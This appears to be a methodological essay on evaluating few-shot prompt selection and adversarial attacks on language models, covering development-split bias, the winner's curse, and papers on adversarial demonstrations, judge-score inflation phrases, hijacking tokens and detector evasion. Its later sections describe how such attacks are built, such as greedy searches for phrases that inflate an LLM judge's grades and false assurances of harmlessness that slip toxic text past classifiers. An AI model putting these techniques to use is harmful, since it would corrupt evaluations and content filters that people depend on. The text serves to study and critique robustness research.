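$$\text{MDL}(P)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\big(y_i\mid x_i,P,\text{examples }1\text{ to }i-1\big).$$

They can disagree. Here are made-up probabilities of the correct answer for two prompts:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
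|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Cross-validation always uses four demonstrations, so it compares only the last column and selects A, with a loss of 0.36 against 0.69 for B. Minimum description length averages over all five columns and selects B, with a loss of 0.88 against 0.96 for A, because A does so badly without demonstrations. It can score all five labels in a single model call, while cross-validation needs five. Both rules use probabilities because accuracy on five examples can take only six values, so many prompts would tie.

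### Close to a random choice

Perez and colleagues tested the rules on LAMA, a benchmark of factual knowledge with prompts such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covers 41 relations, with an average of 12 candidate prompts each. They used nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, and repeated everything with five draws of five examples. Because the order of demonstrations matters, they averaged over all 120 possible orders and used a different test input with each.

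Both rules did slightly better than a random choice. They closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one, and remained 5 to 7 points below the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. For most model sizes, the prompt it chose beat the average prompt in only about 56% of cases, and there was a 27% chance of a drop of about 13%. Raising the number of examples from 5 to 40 brought no consistent improvement, and neither did extra computation or a stricter rule that penalized prompts whose scores varied a lot.

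The same problem affects training settings. ADAPET, a method for brief fine-tuning, had used held-out data to set its stopping point and one other setting. Perez and colleagues instead used minimum description length and cross-validation to choose among the same 16 combinations with 32 labelled examples. Averaged over eight language tasks, the best combination scored 77.2 and a random one 73.9, while those chosen by minimum description length and cross-validation scored 73.4 and 73.0. The last two scores put ADAPET behind PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8), two older methods it had seemed to surpass. That comparison is a little unfair to ADAPET, because Perez and colleagues doubt that such methods were developed without any held-out labels. In a preliminary test, cross-validation needed more than 2,000 to 3,000 labelled examples to beat the average setting on two tasks, and on a third it had still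 not done so with 9,000.

### A development split as small as the training set

Gao and colleagues used a development split the same size as the training set, and compared it with having no split and with having one ten times larger. The table gives their results for RoBERTa-large, always with 16 training examples per class. In SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MRPC, it must decide whether two sentences mean the same. The MRPC figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported paraphrases that are correct with the share of real paraphrases found. The others are accuracies in percent.

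| Training method | Development split | SST-2 | SNLI | TREC | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 79.5 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 77.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | equal to training set | 81.4 | 48.4 | 88.8 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | ten times larger | 83.5 | 52.0 | 89.4 | 79.6 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | none | 92.1 | 75.3 | 84.8 | 70.2 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | equal to training set | 92.7 | 77.2 | 84.8 | 74.5 |
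| Prompt-based fine-tuning | ten times larger | 93.0 | 79.7 | 89.3 | 80.9 |

The experimenters used the same prompt throughout, so they needed the development split only to choose the learning rate, the batch size and when to stop training. They compared 90 combinations of three learning rates, three batch sizes and ten stopping points on as few as 32 examples. In runs without a development split, they used fixed settings from the work on PET.

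How much a development split helps depends heavily on the task. With prompt-based fine-tuning, the largest split improves results over no split by 10.7 points on MRPC but only 0.9 on SST-2. With ordinary fine-tuning, a split the same size as the training set gives slightly worse results than no split on SNLI and MRPC.

The MRPC gain is less impressive because even the best of the six MRPC results is below 81.2, the F1 score a model would get on this test set by always answering "equivalent". Prompt-based fine-tuning with the equal split also varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across five runs, so the standard error of its average is 2.4 points. The table omits the spread for the other split sizes, but if it was similar, the 4.3-point difference between no split and an equal one could be chance.

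A development split ten times the size of the training set has 160 examples per class. On SNLI, ordinary fine-tuning caught up with the full version of Gao and colleagues' method at about 256 training examples per class. Someone who trained on the large development split would already have more than half that number.

The equal-sized split doesn't account for every label that influenced the results, because the experimenters had picked the range of settings in pilot experiments on SST-2 and SNLI. Perez and colleagues therefore put this work in a separate category, where the experimenter develops a method on some datasets and then applies it to others.

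### Why the winner's score is too high

A small development split also gives a misleading estimate of the chosen prompt's accuracy. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and the experimenter scores each on 32 independent examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/32) = 0.071. Some prompts will score above 0.80 by chance, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest score, so that score tends to overstate the prompt's true accuracy.

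For $K$ prompts of equal accuracy $p$ and $n$ examples each, the best score is on average about

$$p+\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average of the highest of $K$ independent values from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four values, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. With ten prompts and 32 examples, the best score is therefore about 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.071 = 0.91. (An exact binomial calculation gives 0.90.) With 320 examples it is about 0.83. The winner's true accuracy is 0.80 in both cases, which a fresh test split would show.

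In practice, all prompts usually face the same examples, and this reduces the excess. If the examples happen to be easy, every score rises, but that doesn't help any one prompt to win. Only the luck that differs between prompts does. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For two prompts of accuracy $p$, where one is right and the other wrong on a share $q$ of the examples,

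$$1-\rho=\frac{q}{2p(1-p)}.$$

If the prompts differ in this way on 8% of the examples, then $1-\rho$ = 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. The factor is 0.5, so the best score on 32 examples is about 0.85 instead of 0.91. The luck that the prompts share can still make the development score on any one split too high or too low, but it averages out over many splits.

This bias probably also affects the comparison by Perez and colleagues. They apparently measured the best prompt's accuracy on the same 120 test inputs used to identify it. If 12 prompts all had a true accuracy of 50% and their scores were independent, the best would appear more than 7 points better than it was, which exceeds the reported gap of 5 to 7 points. The real prompts differed in quality and shared their test inputs, so luck can't explain the whole gap, but extra labels would not have closed all of it. The comparison with random choice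 doesn't have this problem.

When prompts do differ in quality, the question becomes how much of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work this out for normally distributed quality and noise. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$ and the noise specific to each prompt has a standard deviation of $e$, the real share of the lead over the average prompt is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. Take ten prompts with $s$ = 5 points around a mean of 80%, and independent examples:

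| Development examples | Apparent lead | Real lead | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13.3 points | 4.4 points | 8.9 points |
| 320 | 8.4 points | 7.0 points | 1.4 points |

The larger split gives a more honest score and, on average, a better prompt.

### Prompt selection with newer models

Prompt optimizers now automate the search by having a language model write new candidate prompts and keeping those that score best. They typically use far more labelled examples than a few-shot experiment has. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), for example, scores its candidates on up to 300 development examples and repeats this 20 times per run.

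Hu and Tang tested smaller development splits. In their main study, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions. Each rewrite was scored on the same development split and replaced the current version if it scored better. With 16 development examples, the final development score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out examples. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. They had written down their hypothesis and design before the runs began.

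They found the same with the newer Qwen3.5-4B and GEPA, an optimizer that revises prompts based on the model's mistakes. With 16 development examples, GEPA's development score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but held-out accuracy rose by 19.2. On Banking77, a dataset of customer requests to a bank, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 examples, the two measures differed by at most 3 points.

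GEPA's held-out gain was about the same at both sizes. The larger split made the development score more accurate but didn't produce better prompts, even in longer runs. MIPROv2, which searches within a fixed set of instructions, did benefit from the larger split on TREC, where its held-out gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. The results of Perez and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic for a newer model that starts with a poor prompt, since almost any sensible rewrite helps. But 16 examples were not enough when Qwen3.5-4B started from a good instruction. In the four planned runs per task, the development score rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

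Two other recent papers found weaker results on test data than on development data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the development data and 5.2 on the test data. Of the nine variants compared in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), the one with the highest development accuracy (87.2%) scored 75.5% on the test split, which was below the median. A small split can also hide a difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples but differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out examples.

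### What this does to an attack experiment

A victim model tuned on hundreds of labelled examples is no longer few-shot, and it may have better training settings or a better prompt than anyone would have found with 32 examples. Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons between models. A carefully tuned defence may look more robust than a baseline with default settings, even if equal tuning would have removed the difference.

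Selection bias can also distort the measured damage. Suppose the selected prompt has a development score of 91%, a true clean accuracy of 80% and an attacked accuracy of 60% on the test split. An experimenter who takes clean accuracy from the development split would report a relative drop of 34% instead of the correct 25%. Measuring both accuracies on the same test queries avoids the error.

The choice of prompt can change the attack result even if the measurement is correct. Suppose prompt A has a clean accuracy of 85% and an attacked accuracy of 50%, while prompt B has 83% and 60%. If the attack corrects no wrong answers, the attack success rate (ASR) is 41% for A and 28% for B. Selecting for clean accuracy therefore favours A, the more vulnerable prompt. If exactly one of the prompts gives the right answer on 10% of inputs, A scores higher about 64% of the time with 32 development examples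 (ignoring ties) and about 87% of the time with 320. The published ASR thus depends partly on chance when the split is small, while a larger split leads to the more vulnerable prompt being chosen more often.

These numbers are invented, and how often real prompts change rank under attack has to be measured. Research on image recognition offers a rough parallel. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) studies models that must work on both familiar images and images from a different source. Accuracy on the few training images was highest after the last stage of training, while accuracy on images retrieved from elsewhere was highest after the first, so the study selects for both at once. An experimenter could likewise select prompts for clean and attacked accuracy together, but would then have to run the attack on development data, and an attacker's own use of such data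 raises further problems.

### A small development split or none

The best argument for a small development split is that it exposes bad prompts. On 32 examples, a prompt with 50% accuracy scores lower than one with 80% in more than 99% of comparisons, though the same split can hardly separate 83% from 85%. Gao and colleagues call working without development data "shooting in the dark". *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that testing models with unoptimized prompts can be misleading, although it uses 100 to 300 development examples for its own optimization. A development split the same size as the training set at least keeps the total number of labels small, but its labels count towards that total, so a model with 32 training and 32 development examples has used 64 labels.

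*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) argues against using any development split, because extra labelled data is hard to get in the situations few-shot learning is meant for. Using a very small split may also make no difference. *LAMP* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, chose settings with one development image per class on a set of satellite images. The procedure selected the simple fallback version of the method in 19 of 20 cases. With the full development split, the method beat its baseline by 5.3 and 6.7 points on two models.

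Fixed settings remove the selection step and are easy to reproduce. Nookala and colleagues used published settings for their tests on *Adversarial GLUE*. But if earlier researchers tuned such settings on the same benchmark, the labels they used still influence the result, so Perez and colleagues advise against reusing those settings. They also recommend reporting every prompt tried and how the final one was chosen.

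A compromise is to keep a default prompt unless the evidence against it is strong. Lawrence, Kalinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Parameter-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, compute how much of each candidate's measured advantage over a trusted default could be due to chance, and choose only among candidates that pass this check. Their experiments with CLIP and with prompts for Google's Gemini suggest that the method reduces overfitting to small development splits. Caution helped less in Hu and Tang's experiments with repeated rewriting, where none of the stricter rules reliably beat keeping whichever prompt scored better, and one lost 7 to 12 points of the available gain on TREC.

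Choosing among prompts with a handful of examples is barely better than choosing at random, so in an attack experiment the experimenter can instead fix several reasonable prompts in advance, attack the model with each, and report the average ASR and its spread. This needs no development labels, and the spread would show how much the result depends on the prompt. However, five prompts take about five times as many model calls as one, which is a large increase for an attack that already needs thousands per query.

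## Attacks built on some inputs and tested on others

An attacker who wants to fool a model on one known query doesn't need a separate development split, because the attack only has to work on that query and the search for it is part of the attack. The basic form of advICL works this way. It alters the demonstrations separately for each query and is scored on that same query. A universal attack is also supposed to work on inputs the attacker has never seen. Success on the inputs used to build it is weak evidence that it will, so the experimenter has to build the attack on one set of inputs and test it on another.

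### Altered demonstrations on new queries

Wang and colleagues measured how well advICL's altered demonstrations still work when the query changes. They also built a transferable version that uses a group of 15 queries the model originally answers correctly. It runs advICL on each query in turn, starting from the current demonstrations, and keeps a change only if accuracy on the whole group falls. It goes through the group three times, in a new random order each time.

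The table gives results, in percent, for LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations. The first column is the ASR on the query the attack was fitted to. The other two columns give the relative drop in accuracy on other queries.

| Dataset | advICL, own query | advICL, other queries | Transferable version, other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 97.72 | 32.96 | 72.32 |
| SST-2 | 56.42 | 23.80 | 40.95 |
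| TREC | 90.75 | 8.57 | 50.08 |
| RTE | 100.00 | −2.22 | 9.66 |

On RTE, advICL overturned every correct answer when it could tailor the demonstrations to the query, but the same demonstrations slightly improved accuracy on other queries. The 100% success rate applies to an attacker who knows the next query, and it would badly overstate the damage from tampered demonstrations in a prompt that many people use.

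Wang and colleagues write that they sampled the test queries "exclusively from S", the group of 15 queries used to build the attack, but they almost certainly meant queries outside S. The model answers every query in S correctly before the attack, so clean accuracy on test queries drawn from S should be close to 100%. On DBpedia it was 78.55%, about the same as in the main experiment.

### A phrase that inflates a judge's scores

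Language models also grade texts written by people or by other models. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a short phrase that raises the grade of any text it is attached to. Their judges receive instructions but no demonstrations, so this is not strictly a few-shot experiment, and the paper leaves few-shot judges to future work. But the separation between building the attack and testing it is unusually clear.

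Raina and colleagues used two datasets. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. They built the attack on 20% of the articles and conversations and tested it on the other 80%. To build it, they used only two summaries per article and two replies per conversation, which makes 40 summaries from 20 articles and 24 replies from 12 conversations. The test part has 80 articles with 1,280 summaries, and 48 conversations with 288 replies.

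The attack builds the phrase one word at a time by greedy search, each time adding the word from an English word list that most raises the judge's average score. The score is the average of the possible grades from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. The pseudocode differs slightly from the paper's description. It selects candidates again for every word and, for this kind of scoring, uses only one candidate per item, so the search may have used fewer texts at each step but more in total.

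To measure success, Raina and colleagues attach the phrase $\delta$ to one candidate at a time, leave its competitors unchanged, and record its rank. With $M$ items and $N$ candidates per item, the average rank is

$$\bar r(\delta)=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n^{(m)}(\delta),$$

where $r_n^{(m)}(\delta)$ is the rank of candidate $n$ for item $m$ when only that candidate carries the phrase. Without an attack, the average of the ranks 1 to 16 is 8.5. A perfect attack brings it to 1.

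On the test articles, a four-word phrase raised the average overall quality score from 3.73 to 4.74 and improved the average rank from 8.50 to 1.03, so almost every summary with the phrase beat all 15 competitors. The judge was FlanT5-xl, the 3-billion-parameter model on which the attack was built. With the phrase, the average score was at least 4.62 for each of the 16 systems that wrote the summaries, so the effect did not depend on the style of one or two of them.

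Judges that compare two texts and choose the better one were much harder to fool. A phrase built for such comparisons improved the average rank only from 8.50 to 7.96 for overall quality, and another reached 6.32 for factual consistency. For these judges, the paper also separates systems whose summaries were used to build the phrase from those whose summaries were not. The consistency phrase raised a summary's chance of beating one from an unused system by 9.2 points if the summary came from a used system, and by 6.9 points if it did not. The other three phrases had gaps in the same direction, between 0.6 and 2.9 points. The articles were new in both cases, so part of the effect seems to depend on whether the summary comes from a system used to build the phrase.

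Each setting has only one phrase, built on one development split. The 1,280 test summaries make the average rank of that phrase fairly precise, although summaries of the same article are not independent. The test summaries can't show how much the result would change with a phrase built on 20 other articles.

### New inputs and new models

Raina and colleagues then tried the phrases on judges that had played no part in the search. This adds a second kind of novelty, because both the texts and the model are new. For overall quality on SummEval, the average ranks were:

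| Judge | No attack | Four-word phrase |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (used to build the phrase) | 8.50 | 1.03 |
| Llama2-7B | 8.50 | 2.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.50 | 9.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 |

The phrase worked well on Llama2, but on the other two, texts with the phrase ranked lower than texts without it. Transfer was much better on TopicalChat, especially when the judge assessed how well a reply continued the conversation. The only transfer result in the abstract is that transferred phrases can drastically inflate scores, which is true of some combinations of judge and dataset. GPT-3.5's ranks are less fine-grained because its interface gave no probabilities, so the experimenters had to use the plain grade.

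Testing only on new inputs would have missed the failure on GPT-3.5 and Mistral. If an attacker is supposed to have no access to the target model, the experimenter has to keep both that model and the test inputs out of the search.

### Development and test accuracy side by side

Raina and colleagues give no development scores for comparison. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) report both development and test scores in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. They attacked small classifiers, trained on full datasets, by putting a natural-sounding phrase, called a trigger, before every input. They built the triggers on the development split and measured accuracy on the test split. For film reviews from SST-2, the development split contains 872 sentences and the test split 1,821. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent. Without a trigger, accuracy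 was 82 to 89% on both splits.

| Trigger length | Reviews attacked | Development split | Test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | positive | 40.54 | 43.01 |
| 3 words | negative | 21.26 | 19.96 |
| 5 words | positive | 26.35 | 25.85 |
| 5 words | negative | 18.46 | 17.11 |
| 8 words | positive | 27.25 | 26.95 |
| 8 words | negative | 10.05 | 8.55 |

Accuracy is lower on the test split than on the development split in five of the six cases. It would be clearly higher if the triggers had been fitted to peculiarities of the development sentences. The results on SNLI, which has almost 10,000 examples in each split, also differ by less than a point between the two splits.

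The size of the development split explains much of this. Song and colleagues generated 256 candidate triggers and selected one for its effect and its naturalness. The eight-word candidates for negative reviews reduced accuracy to 23% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If they were scored on the roughly 430 negative development reviews, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 2 points. The formula for the real share of a winner's lead then implies that about 4% of the selected trigger's lead would be luck. With 40 reviews, luck would account for nearly a third of the lead.

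Selection alone can also be an effective attack. Song and colleagues generated 256 random sequences of eight words and kept the one that did the most damage. It reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 20.07%, and finding it required no gradients. Testing on a separate split distinguishes random sequences that are harmful on new inputs from those that only happened to work on the inputs used to select them.

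### Choosing the attack on the test queries

Suppose an experimenter tries 256 candidate phrases on 20 test queries that the model normally answers correctly, and reports the best result. Each phrase has a true ASR of 20%, and their successes are independent. The best phrase will probably succeed on nine or ten of the 20 queries, and its measured ASR will average 48%. On new queries, its expected ASR is only 20%. With 200 test queries, the best phrase's measured ASR would still average about 28%. As with prompts, the inflation is smaller if the candidates succeed and fail on the same queries.

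An experimenter can also use the test results to choose the length of the attack phrase. Raina and colleagues tested versions of one to four words. On GPT-3.5, the one-word version had an average rank of 8.32 and the four-word version 9.48. Keeping only the better length for each judge could turn a failed transfer into a marginal success. Raina and colleagues avoid this by showing results for every length.

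Choosing search settings raises the same problem. Song and colleagues compared up to 80 combinations of three settings by attack success and naturalness, but they don't say on which data. Wang and colleagues chose three rounds for the transferable version because further rounds brought little improvement. If they measured this on the queries used for the final results, they had already used the test split to tune the attack, although choosing among a few values with similar results can't have inflated the final results much.

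The first kind of inflation doesn't affect an attack fitted to each query, since the attacker would also try many changes on that query. The second kind still occurs if an experimenter compares ten versions of the search on the test queries and reports the best, because that is selecting on the test split.

### Two learning queries and a thousand test queries

Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) used the smallest development sets here in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*. Their attacker has the model's weights and adds a few tokens to each demonstration so that the model gives a fixed answer, such as "positive", to any query. They built the attack on two queries for film reviews and four each for news topics and harmful requests. The stated test size is 1,000 queries, with five random draws of demonstrations.

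With eight demonstrations on SST-2, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on negative reviews fell from 81.0% to zero, while its accuracy on positive reviews rose from 97.4% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues report the two classes separately because accuracy on a balanced test set would be 50%, the same as random guessing, even though the attacker fully controls the answer. With only two demonstrations, the attack was far weaker, leaving accuracy on negative reviews at 73.4%.

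Two queries are enough, probably because an attack that aims for one fixed answer generalizes easily: the added tokens only have to make the model disregard the query. The transferable version of advICL has to produce different wrong answers for different queries, and it did worse even with more queries to learn from. The five draws don't settle how reliable the two-query approach is, because they vary the demonstrations and the paper doesn't report whether the two learning queries also changed.

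The number of test queries is also uncertain. For harmful requests, the appendix text gives 200, but the table next to it and the main results section give 1,000. A single pass through 200 requests can only produce multiples of 0.5%, which rules out published values such as 33.7%. Either 1,000 requests or five draws of 200 could produce them. AdvBench, the source of the requests, lists only about 500, so 1,000 requests could not all be different. Five draws of 200 is the best explanation, but Zhou and colleagues don't confirm it.

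Their main results on SST-2 fit the same explanation. Of the 120 accuracies, 119 are multiples of 0.2%, or one answer in 500. Averages over five runs with 500 reviews per class would usually fall between these multiples, so the figures seem to come from 1,000 answers in total, either one run with 1,000 reviews or five runs with 200 each.

The uncertainty of the results depends on how many different requests were tested. With four demonstrations, LLaMA-3.1-8B had an ASR of 62.0% on harmful requests. The binomial standard error is 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 different requests and 3.4 for 200. Repeating the same 200 requests with new demonstrations reduces the uncertainty from which demonstrations were drawn, but not from which requests were chosen. The main finding holds either way, since the other attacks on that model had ASRs of 1.5% or less.

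### Duplicates and shared templates

A test split accurately measures how well an attack works on new inputs only if it contains no near-copies of the inputs the attack was built on. Suppose an attack succeeds on 70% of near-copies and 30% of new inputs. If a quarter of the test queries are near-copies, the measured ASR is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, rather than 30%. A larger test split with the same proportion of near-copies would reduce the random error but not this overestimate.

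Related texts can leak in the same way as copies. Raina and colleagues split SummEval by article, which keeps all 16 summaries of an article on the same side. If they had divided the 1,600 summaries at random, the probability that the other 15 summaries of a test summary's article were also in the test split would have been about 0.8<sup>15</sup>, or 3.5%. Over 96% of the test summaries would therefore have described an article that the attack had already seen.

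Datasets with different names can also overlap. SST-2 was made from sentences in Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film reviews, so the two may share individual reviews. Zhou and colleagues built tokens on Rotten Tomatoes and used them successfully on SST-2, which they present as transfer between datasets. The experiment shows that the tokens work with other demonstrations and queries of the same kind, which is useful but a narrower result than the dataset names suggest.

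The prompt template is harder to notice because it is usually identical in both splits. An attack may exploit the template, for example the word "Sentiment:" after the review, and then fail when someone rephrases the prompt. Splitting the queries cannot reveal this, so the experimenter has to build the attack with one template and test it with another, just as Raina and colleagues built attacks on one model and tested them on others.

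### Held-out domains

A random split produces two samples from the same mixture, so similar results on both show only that the attack generalizes to more data from that mixture. Suppose half the data are film reviews and half are product reviews, and a phrase succeeds on 70% of the film reviews and 20% of the product reviews. With a random split, both samples will give an ASR of about 45%. If the experimenter instead builds the phrase on film reviews and holds out the product reviews, the ASR falls from 70% in development to 20% in testing.

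Song and colleagues tested something close to this by moving triggers from SST-2 to IMDB, which has much longer film reviews. Accuracy fell by 28.85 points on positive reviews and 18.13 on negative ones. Within SST-2, even their weakest triggers had caused falls of 46 and 63 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new texts, because the IMDB classifier was a separate model with the same architecture but different training data. A short phrase may also have less influence on a long review. To separate these causes, an experimenter would attack one model on both kinds of text.

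If an attacker can collect examples from the site where the attack will run, a random split of that site's data is a more realistic test than a held-out domain. Testing on a held-out domain shows how well the attack works when the attacker can't collect such examples.

### Attacks written without access to the model

In *ICL-Evader*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) present "zero-query" attacks, which are built without calling the target model. The attacks alter the text to be classified, for instance by adding a false assurance that it is harmless or by imitating the format of the prompt. Because they are not tuned on the target's responses, they cannot overfit as long as their wording is fixed in advance.

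He and colleagues use three tasks: sentiment, with 4,360 examples from SST-2; toxic comments, with 2,500 toxic and 2,500 harmless texts; and illicit advertising, with 2,800 illicit and 2,800 harmless texts. In the last two tasks, they use 80% of the data for training and for choosing demonstrations, and 20% for evaluation. The evaluation sets therefore contain about 500 toxic comments and 560 illicit advertisements on which an attack can succeed, so the standard error of each detection rate is at most about 2 percentage points.

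The paper defines attack success rate (ASR) as the drop, in percentage points, in the share of harmful texts that the model detects. If detection drops from 80% to 20%, the paper reports an ASR of 60% and a separate "relative" ASR of 75%. The relative ASR is closer to the ASR in other papers.

The headline figure is the highest result across several attacks and tasks, given as up to 95.3% in the abstract and up to 95.7% in the list of contributions. Reporting the highest result is a form of selection, even if no attack was fitted to data. The margin over older attacks, which achieve at most a few percent under the same conditions, is far too large for selection to explain, but selection could easily affect the ranking of two similar variants.

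Defences, like attacks, need to be built on some inputs and tested on others. One defence in the study, which adds adversarial examples to the demonstrations, cut the ASR of false assurances on toxic comments from 62.2% to 4.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. If the assurances in the demonstrations resemble those in the test, the model may have learned to ignore a particular wording, and an attacker would only have to rephrase it. The illicit advertisements come from two sources, search engines and social networks, so an experimenter could make the test harder by choosing the demonstrations and the defence on one source and running the attacks, with new wording, on the other.

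## Few-shot fine-tuning tested on Adversarial GLUE: five training runs and a small test set

Experimenters can also give every model the same attacked inputs instead of searching for new attacks on each one. In 2023, Nookala and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned on a few examples, using attacked inputs from Adversarial GLUE. They repeated the training five times to see how much the results varied, but tested every run on the same small set of inputs. Averaging over the runs reduces the effect of which training examples were chosen, but the results still depend on which inputs are in the test set.

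### Four few-shot methods and full fine-tuning

The main results all use ALBERT-xxlarge-v2, a model with 235 million parameters that fills in blanks. The few-shot methods learn from 64 labelled examples per class:

- Classic fine-tuning is ordinary fine-tuning with a new classification layer.
- LM-BFF is the prompt-based fine-tuning of Gao and colleagues, with one demonstration per class added to each input.
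- PET trains a separate model on each of four phrasings of the prompt and combines their predictions.
- iPET trains in three rounds. Between rounds, the models label some of 500 unlabelled texts, which then serve as extra training data.

For comparison, full fine-tuning uses the complete training sets, with 2,490 examples for RTE and 392,702 for MNLI.

Besides SST-2 and RTE, the tasks include QQP (deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing), QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and MNLI, which has the same three classes as SNLI. MNLI counts as two tasks because it has separate test data for kinds of text that occur in its training set (MNLI-m) and kinds that don't (MNLI-mm). The table gives the percent accuracy on the adversarial examples, with the standard deviation across runs.

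| Task | Full fine-tuning | Classic fine-tuning | LM-BFF | iPET | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.8 | 56.2 ± 2.2 | 54.1 ± 0.9 | 65.9 ± 1.4 | 61.7 ± 1.7 |
| QQP | 56.4 | 57.2 ± 8.8 | 46.2 ± 6.4 | 59.6 ± 9.9 | 59.3 ± 1.6 |
| MNLI-m | 51.8 | 37.7 ± 9.3 | 47.1 ± 1.5 | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 55.6 ± 4.5 |
| MNLI-mm | 44.2 | 41.6 ± 9.3 | 40.1 ± 3.2 | 47.2 ± 1.3 | 44.8 ± 5.8 |
| RTE | 73.0 | 53.3 ± 1.6 | 58.8 ± 3.8 | 58.1 ± 5.2 | 54.0 ± 4.1 |
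| QNLI | 63.8 | 59.6 ± 5.6 | 61.5 ± 4.2 | 57.4 ± 3.8 | 67.9 ± 1.6 |

Nookala and colleagues measure robustness by the relative drop from clean to attacked accuracy. Averaged over the tasks, the drop is 36.9% for LM-BFF, 35.3% for full fine-tuning, 28.1% for iPET and 27.2% for PET. They conclude that LM-BFF is less robust than full fine-tuning, but that few-shot fine-tuning with unlabelled data or several prompts is more robust.

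### Which adversarial examples?

Adversarial GLUE has a public development split and a much larger test split. Wang and colleagues (2021) report most of the split sizes, and a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows how the MNLI development examples are divided.

| Task | Development split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 1,420 |
| QQP | 78 | 422 |
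| MNLI-m | 121 | 1,864 together with MNLI-mm |
| MNLI-mm | 162 | (see MNLI-m) |
| RTE | 81 | 304 |
| QNLI | 148 | 968 |

One of Nookala and colleagues' captions mentions the test split. But according to the AdvGLUE website, the benchmark's maintainers released that split only in January 2024, and until then researchers had to submit their models to get a test score. The published accuracies suggest that Nookala and colleagues scored the few-shot models on the development split. An average accuracy over five runs on 78 examples is always a multiple of 1/390, or about 0.26 percentage points, so most values with one decimal place are impossible. All 12 adversarial accuracies of LM-BFF and classic fine-tuning are possible given the sizes of the development sets. If the accuracies came from the test split, the probability that all 12 would fit these sizes would be only about 0.2%. In the paper's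 other experiments, 18 of 19 adversarial accuracies fit the development sizes.

The scores for full fine-tuning seem to come from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. All 14, clean and adversarial, match the scores that Wang and colleagues published for ALBERT, and they measured the adversarial ones on the test split. The comparison is therefore probably between few-shot models tested on 738 examples and a fully trained model tested on 4,978 different ones.

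The drops on individual tasks contain another mistake. For full fine-tuning, all six accuracy drops match values calculated from ALBERT's attacked accuracy and the clean accuracy of RoBERTa, another model that Wang and colleagues tested. The drop on RTE, for example, should be 17.4% instead of 15.7%. The average of 35.3% correctly uses ALBERT's clean scores.

### A gap of 1.6 points

The relative drops for LM-BFF and full fine-tuning differ by only 1.6 points. Full fine-tuning has no published spread across runs, and the AdvGLUE leaderboard lists ALBERT as a single model. The standard error of one run equals the standard deviation between runs, which can't be estimated from a single run.

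The different test examples add more uncertainty. By the binomial formula, the choice of development examples gives LM-BFF's average attacked accuracy a standard error of up to 1.9 points, or 2.3 points of relative drop, which is already more than the gap. The results on individual tasks are also inconclusive. Nookala and colleagues write that LM-BFF was less robust on four of the six tasks, but their accuracy drops show this on only three (SST-2, QQP and RTE).

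### Standard deviations and standard errors

Each adversarial accuracy in the table is an average over five runs, so its standard error is the reported standard deviation divided by √5. This is 3.9 points for classic fine-tuning on QQP (57.2 ± 8.8) and 0.4 points for LM-BFF on SST-2 (54.1 ± 0.9).

A difference between two methods has a larger standard error than either method's average. On QQP, classic fine-tuning is 11.0 points ahead of LM-BFF, with a standard error of √(3.9² + 2.9²) = 4.9 points. This difference of 2.3 standard errors is borderline significant, because five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. With five runs per method, the usual significance threshold therefore rises from 1.96 to at least 2.3 standard errors.

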